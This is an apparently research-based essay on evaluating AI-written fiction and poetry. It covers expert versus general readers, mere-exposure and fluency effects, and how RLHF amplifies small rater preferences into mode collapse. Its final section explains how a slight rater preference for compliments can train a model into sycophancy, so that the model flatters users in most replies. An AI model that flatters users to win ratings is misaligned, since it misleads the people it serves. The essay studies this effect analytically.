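A test for flattery works best when the evaluator knows the right answer, but a poem doesn't have one. Two people can read it with equal care and disagree without either being wrong. An evaluator whose raters disagree in this way must decide whether to average their votes, report them separately or trust some raters more. Experts are the obvious raters to trust more, and doing so can change the result, because experts and ordinary readers have chosen opposite winners from the same pairs of texts.

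### The same passages, two groups of readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people and AI models imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. The people were 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, and the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers and models worked from the same prompt, which contained 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen in the passage.

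For 30 of the authors, all living, the team then fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o by training it further on that author's complete works.

Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage without being told which was which. The 28 writers served as trained readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers from Britain and the United States judged the same pairs. In half of the 10,920 judgments, readers chose the better-written passage, having been asked to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. In the other half, they chose the passage closer to the author's style, with a real passage by the author for comparison. Readers were not asked which passage they preferred, although the paper's title refers to preference.

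The table gives the odds ratios, with the AI's win rate in brackets:

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When the models had only a prompt, trained readers thought the human passages were better written, while general readers thought the AI passages were better written. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups chose the AI passages.

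The odds ratios look more dramatic than the win rates because the paper divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds, which counts the same gap twice. If the AI wins 58 of 100 comparisons, its odds are 58/42, or 1.38, and the human odds are 42/58, or 0.72. Dividing one by the other gives about 1.9. The square root of the odds ratio gives the AI's plain odds of winning, so a ratio of 1.87 means odds of 1.37 and a win rate of 1.37/2.37, or 58%. Reading 1.87 as the plain odds would give 65%, and reading 5.42 that way would give 84% instead of 70%. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' first verdict as a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing, but human passages won only about two and a half to three times as often as AI ones.

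The averages also hide a large difference between the three models, all of which are now old. When the models were prompted but not fine-tuned, trained readers chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's passages for quality 19% of the time and Claude's 43% of the time, with a confidence interval for Claude that included 50%.

### Agreement and clichés

Trained readers agreed with one another far more than general readers did. For quality, their kappa was 0.41 on the prompted passages and 0.67 on the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among general readers. For style, their kappa was 0.58 and 0.54, compared with 0.10 and 0.26 among general readers.

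A kappa of 0.67 means that two trained readers picked the same passage roughly 84% of the time, even though their votes as a whole split only 58 to 42 in favor of AI. The general readers can have a low kappa and still prefer one side. If every general reader had a 70% chance of choosing the AI passage in every pair, kappa would be zero and the AI would still win easily.

In one pair, a human and prompted GPT-4o each imitated the novelist Tony Tulathimutte. GPT-4o wrote that the weeks "stretched out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle", and all three trained readers chose the human passage, which one of them praised for its restraint. When the same human passage was paired with the fine-tuned model's version, all three chose the AI version, and one called the human passage distant and expository. Readers can admire restraint next to overwritten prose but find it flat next to livelier prose,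 so a vote reflects the pairing as much as either passage.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also counted clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed candidates in each passage, two of the researchers checked the list separately, and the team kept only phrases both accepted. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, tended to rate passages with more clichés as more likely to be AI-written, with a correlation of 0.60. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

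The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reversed the verdict by removing detectable quirks such as clichés, but clichés probably explain a fairly small part of the reversal. They accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the trained readers' choices on the prompted passages, and for 1.3%, indistinguishable from zero, after fine-tuning. Adding two other features of the prose raised the first figure to only 25.4%. The researchers didn't measure most of what trained readers disliked.

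### What the reversal covers

The human passages were imitations by writers early in their careers, so the result doesn't show that AI writes better than Atwood or Rushdie. The imitators had 20 extracts to work from, while each fine-tuned model had trained on everything published by the author it imitated. A 450-word passage is also too short to show whether a writer can sustain a plot.

The trained readers' 58% is the least certain of the four fine-tuning results. Its confidence interval, 52% to 64%, accounts for each reader voting many times. It doesn't account for the small number of fine-tuned passages: there were only 30, and the trained readers judged each one nine times for quality. Since those readers mostly agreed about individual passages, their 270 votes contain much less information than 270 independent opinions would. An interval that accounted for this would be wider and might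 include 50%.

Whether the two groups still differed after fine-tuning depended on the sample. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion paper that counted majority votes, found no significant difference. With the full sample of general readers, Chakrabarty and colleagues found a significant difference, with general readers favouring the AI more. They also cite a 2026 blind quiz in *The New York Times*, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. People chose whether to take the quiz, but the result suggests that the general readers weren't unusual.

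### Why non-experts liked AI poems

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found a similar preference in poetry in 2024. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) notes that the AI poems came from GPT-3.5. The study is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can write, but it's still useful for what it suggests about readers.

Porter and Machery collected five poems by each of ten well-known English-language poets, according to eWeek, and compared them with AI poems in the same poets' styles. In one experiment, people guessed which poems were by AI and did slightly worse than chance. In another, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Nature Asia reports that people who knew nothing about authorship rated the AI poems more favourably than the human ones. People who were told that a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 of the qualities, whoever had written it.

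Porter and Machery suggest that readers preferred the AI poems because they were simpler and more direct. PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI generated from human written poetry* quotes their explanation that non-experts found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the complexity of the human poems for AI-generated incoherence. Readers expected to like human poems more, so they assumed that the poems they liked were human.

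This is plausible, and an evaluator could test it by giving half the readers a short note explaining each poem. If the AI's lead shrank among those readers, difficulty was probably a cause. Some of the difficulty also has little to do with the poems' quality. Shakespeare, one of the poets, is hard to read partly because his English is four centuries old.

Critics of the study responded harshly. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). If he is right about the poems, the ratings are still good evidence of what non-experts enjoyed, but poor evidence of which poems were better.

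### Readers who value different things

Davis's complaint assumes that readers can be wrong about a poem's quality. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) assumes instead that what counts as good writing depends on the reader. It treats each reader as giving a weight to every feature of a text and adding up the results.

In an invented example, story A scores 0.9 for readability and 0.3 for variety of themes, and story B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.8 and variety a weight of 0.2 values A at 0.78 and B at 0.48. A second reader with those weights swapped values A at 0.42 and B at 0.72. Averaging the two readers' values gives 0.60 for each story, a tie, even though the first reader prefers A and the second prefers B.

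The researchers measured 17 features of 1,471 stories from five earlier studies, which had 101 readers in total. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher, then looked at which features it relied on. The readers fell into two groups. In the group that included most of the non-experts, sentence structure, vocabulary and readability predicted ratings best. In the group that included most of the experts, variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in emotional tone mattered more.

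The studies also differed enormously in how often readers favoured AI. These are the results for four of them:

| Human texts | AI | Readers | AI favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses by ordinary writers | A small fine-tuned model | Business students | 57.6% |
| Stories by writing students | 12 models | Literature students | 23.0% |
| Film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | Literary experts | 13.1% |
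| Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Critics and writers | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues think that readers' different priorities explain much of this. But the lower rows of the table have better human writers as well as more expert readers. Business students might well have preferred *The New Yorker* too. Comparing the two groups of readers raises the same problem, because most experts and non-experts read different texts, and a feature can predict a person's ratings only if it varies among the texts that person read. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same pairs, and the groups still disagreed about the prompted passages, which is better evidence of a real difference between experts and other readers.

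Readers can disagree widely even within one small, fairly uniform group. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology undergraduates compared 60 pairs of AI stories on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, then chose a favourite. In each pair, one story came from GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length before answering, and the other came from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, which are not.

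Across all six questions, the students' agreement averaged 0.070 on Krippendorff's alpha, close to chance. On the overall choice, pairs of students agreed 51.9% of the time, while chance would give 50%. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in 60.0% and 62.9% of votes at two reasoning settings, and DeepSeek-R1 won 42.9% of votes against DeepSeek-V3. None of these three results was clearly different from an even split.

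The researchers argue that the students had different tastes and weren't choosing at random. Some of their evidence is weak. They cite three pairs on which all seven students agreed, but seven people tossing coins would agree on about one pair in 60. They also note that most students' overall choices matched their answers on at least one of the separate qualities, but someone who picked a story on a whim and then gave it high marks for everything would produce the same pattern.

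Individual students leaned in opposite directions, which is better evidence that their tastes differed. One chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. If all seven had shared the same 55% tendency to choose it, nearly all of them should have fallen between about 43% and 68%. The students would need to repeat some comparisons to show how much of their disagreement came from taste and how much from inconsistency.

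The stories were also close in quality. An earlier study used the same five criteria on stories that varied much more, and its readers' averaged ratings were far more reliable. Low agreement may therefore mean only that two good models are hard to separate. In that case, a bigger panel would give a more precise win rate, but the evaluator still couldn't promise a particular reader that they would like the winner.

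The students tended to favour stories with shorter sentences, but in the film synopses that Marco and colleagues analysed, the AI texts that business students favoured had longer sentences on average. This difference probably makes it harder to find a general formula for what readers like.

### The case for trusting experts

David Hume made the classic argument for expert judgment in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste". Hume accepted that beauty is a feeling in the person, not a property of the object, but he denied that everyone's feelings are equally good evidence. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One says it is good but tastes slightly of leather, and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

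Hume thought that good critics detect things in a work that other people miss. He said they need good sense, fine discrimination, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He believed that such critics are rare and that their joint verdict is the true standard of taste.

By these criteria, most of Porter and Machery's raters were poorly qualified. Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* that 90.4% of the raters seldom read poetry and about two-thirds didn't know the poet they had been assigned. They argue that such readers' ratings favor writing that is easy to read over writing with depth and lasting value. They propose instead a 15-question questionnaire based on how publishers decide whether to accept a story.

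Originality is hard to recognise without practice and comparison. In a prompted imitation of Junot Díaz, Gemini described tears as "a torrent that mirrored the storm inside you". The image might seem vivid to someone who rarely reads fiction, but anyone who has read a few hundred novels will have seen emotions described as a storm many times.

The trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study fit Hume's account fairly well. They agreed without conferring, they quoted the phrases that had put them off, and the clichés they disliked could be counted in the text, like the key found in the barrel. When Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues gave literary scholars very short stories without the authors' names, the scholars' ratings tended to rise with the authors' experience. The sample was small, and experience partly reflects other experts' earlier approval, but the scholars were at least not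 judging at random.

Hume also accepted that people can sometimes differ in taste without anyone being wrong. He wrote that a man may prefer Ovid when young and Tacitus at fifty. The seven students could all have been good judges and still have disagreed.

### Fashions among critics

Agreement among experts may only mean that they had the same teachers. In his essay, Hume wrote that ranking John Bunyan equal to Joseph Addison was as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as a mountain. But Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now far more famous than Addison's essays, which have few readers outside universities.

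Hume relied on time to guard against fashion. Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, so no passing taste could explain his reputation. This test is sensible, but it takes too long for a company that has to release a model next month.

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, all the trained readers and all the human passages came from American writing programmes. One reader preferred a human passage because it shows things that the AI's version tells the reader directly. "Show, don't tell" is standard advice in writing classes and frequently good advice, but George Eliot often tells her readers things. If the human writers and the trained readers had learned the same rules, the human passages had an advantage that they might not have had with critics from elsewhere.

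Researchers have reason to choose experts from different backgrounds, such as editors, translators and critics from several countries, and to check whether those groups agree. They also have reason to consider what counts as expertise, since someone who has read a thousand romance novels has more of the practice Hume asked of critics, at least in romance, than a graduate student who has read six.

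### Penalising signs of AI

Trained readers may have marked the prompted passages down because they recognised them as AI writing. Hiding the authorship doesn't help much if readers can infer it from the prose. Porter and Machery's experiment shows that people rate the same poem lower when they think a machine wrote it.

The trained readers' verdicts on quality and style correlated at 0.64 for the prompted passages, but at only 0.39 after the models were fine-tuned. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that the readers noticed something AI-like in the style and marked down the quality as a result.

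They also report that the higher Pangram's AI score for a prompted passage, the less often trained readers chose it. But Pangram scored nearly every human passage near 0 and nearly every prompted AI passage near 1, so the score did little more than identify which passages were by AI. Its estimated effect on the trained readers' choices was −2.01 in log-odds, almost the same as the −2.02 estimated for AI authorship itself. The analysis therefore mostly repeats the finding that these readers disliked the AI passages, and it doesn't show whether they disliked them for being AI.

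Readers can also prefer human work that they don't recognise as human. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), avid readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word extracts from recent books. They couldn't reliably tell which was which, but when reading closely they chose the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%). When reading for immersion, they chose it in 19 of 30 (63%), too small a sample to rule out chance. The study tested translation, which differs from original fiction.

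Even if experts do react to signs of AI, they aren't obviously wrong to. A cliché is a phrase worn out by overuse, and a model that uses the same phrase in a million stories can wear it out quickly. The phrase really is worse for a reader who has already seen it 50 times, though it may work well for someone seeing it for the first time. The evaluator needs to know which of these people will be reading the output.

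### Accessibility as a merit

Being easy to understand is also a merit in itself. A reader who gives up on a poem halfway through doesn't benefit from its depth. Porter and Machery found that people liked the simpler poems, which reflects badly on popular taste only if simplicity has no value. A company that wants verses for birthday cards should ask the people who buy the cards, and a professor's low opinion of the verses matters little.

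But a quick comparison favours accessibility more than ordinary reading does. In two minutes, a rater can see nearly all the merits of a poem that makes sense at once, but will miss those that emerge only after several readings. An evaluator who cares about lasting value could ask readers a week later which poem they remember or would like to read again. This would test the argument for depth without assuming that experts are right.

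### What fine-tuning changes

The fine-tuning result weakens the case that trained readers are prejudiced against AI, but doesn't rule it out. They chose GPT-4o's prompted passages 19% of the time and its fine-tuned ones 58% of the time, so they weren't set on choosing human writing whatever the text was like. However, fine-tuning removed both the overwritten prose and the recognisable signs of AI, so readers who object to bad prose and readers who object to AI would both have changed their votes.

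Anyone who cited the trained readers' first verdict as proof that people write better than machines also has to take these readers seriously when they choose the AI passages.

For general readers, the same comparison gives 62% and 70%. They apparently noticed an improvement too, which counts against the idea that they just like bland, generic text. But the change was only 8 percentage points, compared with 39 among trained readers. Both changes are approximate because the fine-tuned passages covered 30 authors and the prompted ones 50. A developer who asked only general readers would have seen the AI win both times and might have concluded that the prompted version was good enough.

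Experts are useful even when the product is for everyone, because they are more sensitive to changes in the writing and can say what bothered them. They are also expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid them $7.50 for each comparison of quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. An evaluator could use a few experts to find faults during development and a larger sample of the intended readers to test whether the result suits them. Both groups should judge some of the same pairs, and the evaluator should publish each group's win rates separately.

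An evaluator could test whether experts are judging the prose or the author by changing only the label on a passage. Half the experts would read a prompted AI passage labelled as the work of a human novelist, and the other half would read the same passage labelled as AI. The evaluator would explain the experiment to everyone afterwards. If the passage gets equally low ratings under both labels, the experts are objecting to the writing. Part of their objection is to the author if the passage rates much higher under the novelist's name. Asking experts to guess the author isn't enough, because someone who dislikes a passage may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it.

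## Why familiar text wins and what that does to variety

Porter and Machery suggested that readers liked the AI poems because the poems were easier to understand. Decades earlier, psychologists had found similar preferences with simpler material, such as nonsense words and statements about cities. These preferences matter for training as well as ranking, because if raters prefer familiar text, a model trained on their ratings may write less and less of anything else.

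### People like what they have met before

The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after meeting it repeatedly, even without learning anything about it. For *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc told 72 people that the experiment was about pronouncing foreign words. They saw nonsense words such as "afworbu" for about two seconds each and said them aloud. Some words came up once, others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then said that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked people to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or good.

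Some people saw a given word often and others saw it rarely, so a word's pleasant sound couldn't explain the result. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less. If exposure made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 4,096. Practice at saying the words might have explained the better ratings, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with characters that looked Chinese, which people only looked at. The effect appeared for all but one character.

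Zajonc also noticed that words with pleasant meanings are more common in print than their opposites. This is weaker evidence, because people may write more about what they like. He gives the example of roses, which people may like because there are so many, or grow in such numbers because they like them. The experiments avoid this problem. However, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* notes that some recent work calls the evidence for mere exposure "mixed".

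### Easy text seems truer

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take something in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones more often.

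The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, about 0.49 across 70 studies. People also tend to like things more when they are easy to perceive, according to Wänke and Hansen's 2015 review, *Relative Processing Fluency*.

A rater comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject may therefore trust the one with smoother, more conventional phrasing without checking either. But as with the poems, being easy to follow can also be a merit.

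### When familiarity lowers liking

In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting showed students slides of Impressionist paintings, showing the lesser-known ones four times as often as the famous ones. The students then preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who hadn't seen the slides did. Critics think well of all these paintings, so it remained possible that exposure helps only good art.

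*Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), by Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, tested the effect of repeated exposure using landscapes by John Everett Millais, whom critics respect, and Thomas Kinkade, whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to a press release, *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw some of the paintings more often than others over seven weeks of classes and then rated 60 images on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it.

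Accounts of the Millais result differ, so the drop in liking for Kinkade is the safer finding. The Tennessee release reports no significant change for Millais, while the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* quotes one of the researchers as saying that students liked Millais more after exposure.

Meskin thinks the students needed time to notice the garish colours and hackneyed imagery, much as a badly made beer can seem fine at the first sip. If he is right, a first impression can differ from a settled judgment, and a rater who reads each output once can give only the first impression.

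In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting objects that one painter can't represent all bad art. He would want at least two bad painters and two good ones, all from the same period. Overexposure alone can also put people off, and students might tire of brightly coloured pictures sooner than muted ones, whatever their quality. Still, Cutting accepts that exposure might work differently for good and bad art.

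The team's plans for a follow-up had a different problem. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) say they considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan as bad art but dropped them because they had come to like them. If researchers exclude every bad painting they come to like, their results are much more likely to confirm that people don't come to like bad paintings.

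None of this involved AI text, but an evaluator could run a similar test fairly cheaply. People would read a few outputs from each of two models every day for two weeks and vote for the better model on the first and last days. If the winner changed, the usual single vote would be a poor guide to what regular users will think.

### From a small preference to a large one

Mode collapse occurs when a trained model narrows to a few similar outputs even though many good ones are possible. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked five times for a joke about coffee and each time tells the one where the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. The paper attributes part of mode collapse to typicality bias in preference ratings, a tendency to rate more predictable text higher when the outputs are otherwise equally good.

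To measure predictability, they use a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. The more probable a base model finds a text, the more typical the text is. They then assume that the reward an output earns from raters has two parts, apart from noise:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text under the base model)

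The number α is the weight on predictability. If it is zero, raters don't care how typical a text is.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and found that the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

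A weight of 0.57 is fairly modest. The researchers measured predictability as the average log-probability per token, so a gap of one unit means that one answer's tokens were on average 2.7 times as probable as the other's. If the weight has the units that the formula implies, the more predictable answer would then win 64% of the time. Most gaps are smaller. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), a study of short stories by small models, found average gaps of 0.30 to 0.45 between the two stories in a pair. A gap of 0.4 would give the more predictable story about 56% of votes.

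Training can turn this small preference into a large one. Besides rewarding outputs that score well, RLHF usually penalises the model for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best compromise gives each text a probability proportional to:

(base probability) × e^(reward/β)

Since the reward includes α × log(base probability), e^(reward/β) includes the base probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying the two together gives:

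(base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

Both α and β are positive, so the power is above 1. When several texts are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving only the term raised to that power.

Suppose a base model tells three equally funny coffee jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α equals β, the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new shares of about 66%, 24% and 11%. If the penalty is weaker, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, the power is 6.7 and the shares become about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. This can happen even if raters only slightly prefer the first joke and don't dislike the other two.

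Meskin and colleagues had raised a similar possibility for paintings, that exposure decides people's preferences only among works of equal quality. If familiarity works the same way for AI outputs, it would matter most where many outputs are about equally good, as with jokes and stories, and least where one answer is plainly right.

Collecting more ratings wouldn't solve the problem, because the reward model would only learn the raters' shared lean more precisely.

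### Weak points in the argument

Two equally correct answers can differ in quality, because one may be clearer, better organised or more complete. The clearer answer may well be more predictable too, in which case 0.57 partly measures a reasonable preference for clarity.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found it hard to separate quality from predictability. They tried three ways of getting a small model, Zephyr, to produce pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. When they asked it for an improbable story, it wrote melodrama that was no less predictable than usual. When they raised the randomness of its word choices, the stories became less predictable, but one described a river that appears on a map and also "hasn't existed for centuries". They also picked the less predictable of the model's ordinary stories, but some of those didn't make sense either.

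The two researchers then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. Eight pairs and two raters are too few to show much, but a rater who preferred the predictable stories here would often have chosen the better story.

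Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text, which is the sum over its tokens. For a 200-token story, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the sum. With β = 0.1, the power would then be 1.03 instead of 6.7, and stories with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would change to 50.5%, 29.8% and 19.7%.

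A power of 1.03 can still matter, because whole stories differ enormously in probability. A gap of 0.4 in log probability per token adds up to 80 over 200 tokens, and the extra 0.03 would multiply the base model's odds in favour of the more predictable story by about ten. The argument correctly predicts the direction of the change, but the 0.57 alone isn't enough to calculate how much variety training will remove.

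Finally, a base model's probabilities reflect its training text, not what a particular rater has read. To test whether familiarity itself makes raters prefer a text, an evaluator could use Zajonc's design. Half the raters would first do an unrelated task that includes several texts in one model's style, and then all the raters would compare the same pairs. If those who had seen the style earlier chose it more often, exposure would be the cause, since the texts would be equally clear to both groups.

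If typicality mostly breaks ties, it should also show up most in votes where the rater calls one answer only slightly better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded these votes when testing models because raters were so inconsistent when they judged the same pair again. A developer could train one reward model with these votes and one without, then check whether the one trained without them favours predictable text less.

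### Where in training the variety goes

Preference ratings usually enter late in training, so if they were the main cause of mode collapse, most of the loss of variety should come late too. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage. They compared two versions: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practised on tasks with checkable results.

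The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows how each stage changed this, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

| | Imitation | Preference pairs | Checkable tasks | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In both versions, most of the loss in variety came before the model was trained on any preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues link this early loss to the example answers each version learned to imitate. Think's came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Training on preference pairs did reduce Instruct's variety considerably, but the pairs were synthetic and a GPT model judged some of them, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of human raters. Human taste may also have had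 an indirect effect, if the models that wrote the example answers had learned from human ratings.

Training a model to imitate people doesn't have to make its output less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Skobelev, Fithian and Han trained four models on people's survey answers and solutions to programming problems. Some models started out less varied than people and others more varied, but with enough human examples, all of them moved towards the human level. The study didn't test fiction, but its result suggests that the choice of examples matters more than imitation itself.

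The loss of variety isn't all bad, because some of what disappears is mistakes. On tasks with right answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety was lost among the correct outputs alone. For instructions with checkable requirements, such as a required format, about 83% of the lost variety was among correct answers. For a set of short programming problems it was 38%, and the rest came from removing wrong answers.

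Nobody can make that split for stories, because they have no answer key. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and after training the figure fell to about 2.6. An LLM judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost variety was probably just incoherence. But a version of Olmo trained without imitation or preference pairs kept nearly all of the variety and won only about half its comparisons, so better stories came with less variety.

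Think's stories became more varied in wording but more alike in content. The study's score for word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An evaluator who checks only for repeated phrases could conclude that the model had become more inventive.

### Getting some of it back

Zhang and colleagues propose changing the request. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. When asked directly for a story about a bear, the model repeatedly wrote about an old bear ambling through the forest. With the new prompt, it also wrote about Bernard, a bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle.

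This conflicts with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that developers can't fix the problem after training. They found that making Think answer without writing out its reasoning didn't restore variety. But they didn't test asking for several answers with probabilities, so their conclusion is too broad. The trained model can still produce unusual stories, though it rarely does when someone asks for just one.

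But the new prompt's success doesn't show that raters caused the collapse. The prompt could work equally well on a model that became repetitive by imitating two other models.

### Models as judges

If training makes a model write more predictably, it might also make the model prefer predictable writing when it serves as an LLM judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Copies from each stage of training wrote stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Training did make the writing more predictable. Measured with an outside model, the trained models' stories were 7–9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24–25% less for Zephyr.

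The models' preferences as judges hardly changed. When they were asked which story was better, no judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten writing prompts, but growth of more than about five points is unlikely even for the pairs that differed most. LLM judges aren't necessarily neutral, since the untrained OLMo-2 model already slightly preferred predictable stories, and larger judges may behave differently.

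Asking which story was more creative caused a worse problem. Every trained judge failed a check that paired a story with a copy of itself whose words were in random order. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version as more creative 87% of the time, but when asked which was better, it chose the intact story 88% of the time. Testing a small model on scrambled text before using it to judge creativity would catch this failure.

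Reward models show a different kind of preference for the familiar. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that they rank answers by the model they were built from slightly higher than other reward models do. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models trained on datasets with many answers by Llama, Qwen and Gemma, including votes from Arena, may favour those models' recognisable styles. Some of the preference for familiar text may therefore arise after people have finished rating.

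### Why single votes miss repetition

A vote between two outputs contains no information about what else either model would have written. Suppose a parent wants a new bear story every night for ten nights. Model A writes a polished story about an old bear in the mist, then writes it nine more times with small changes. Model B writes ten different stories, seven good and three a bit odd. An evaluator shows each of ten raters the two stories from a different night. All ten might reasonably choose A's story, because each sees it for the first time.

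A's win rate is then 100%, but by the third night the child is complaining. No rater made a mistake, and hiring 10,000 raters wouldn't help, because none of them would see two of A's stories either. The Bradley-Terry model can't recover the missing information, since its only inputs are which systems were compared and which won. A reward model trained on these votes has the same limitation because it scores each story separately. The tenth copy gets the same score as the first, although it is worth almost nothing to the parent.

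As with clichés, repetition across outputs bothers only readers who see several of them, such as a teacher marking 30 essays or an editor reading a pile of submissions. A rater who judges dozens of outputs in a row may start to notice it too, but then the same story will get a lower rating late in the session than early on, and the evaluator will have trouble telling why.

Evaluators can have people judge whole sets of outputs, but they can also detect some repetition by counting. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde counted the names of 88,919 characters in 44,782 stories by 20 models and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. A reader who sees the name Elara in only one story has no reason to object to it. The researchers measured repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random share a name.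 If 8 of 20 characters are called Elara and the other 12 all have different names, that chance is (8 × 7)/(20 × 19), or about 15%.

With ordinary prompts, the average chance was 7.3%. Banning a list of names mostly moved the repetition to other names, and led the models to invent more names that no real person has. The researchers reduced the chance to 0.4% by asking for several sets of names with probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, and keeping a running count so that names already in use became less likely. It is better to count every name, because a search limited to known favourites such as Elara would have missed the new ones.

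## What happens when ratings become the target

Typicality bias is one example of how training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in a model. The same amplification applies to anything else raters mildly prefer, including compliments and agreement.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose two replies to the baker both give the correct 425 °F, but one also compliments the loaf. If the compliment multiplies that reply's odds of winning by 1.12, the figure Prolific found for a typical difference in sycophancy, it wins 53% of votes. A reward model that has learned this preference exactly will score it 0.113 higher than the other reply.

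Training multiplies each reply's odds by e^(reward/β), where β is the penalty for changing the model. Suppose raters only slightly prefer replies that compliment the loaf, and the model used to compliment it half the time. After training, it will do so 76% of the time with β = 0.1 and 91% with β = 0.05.

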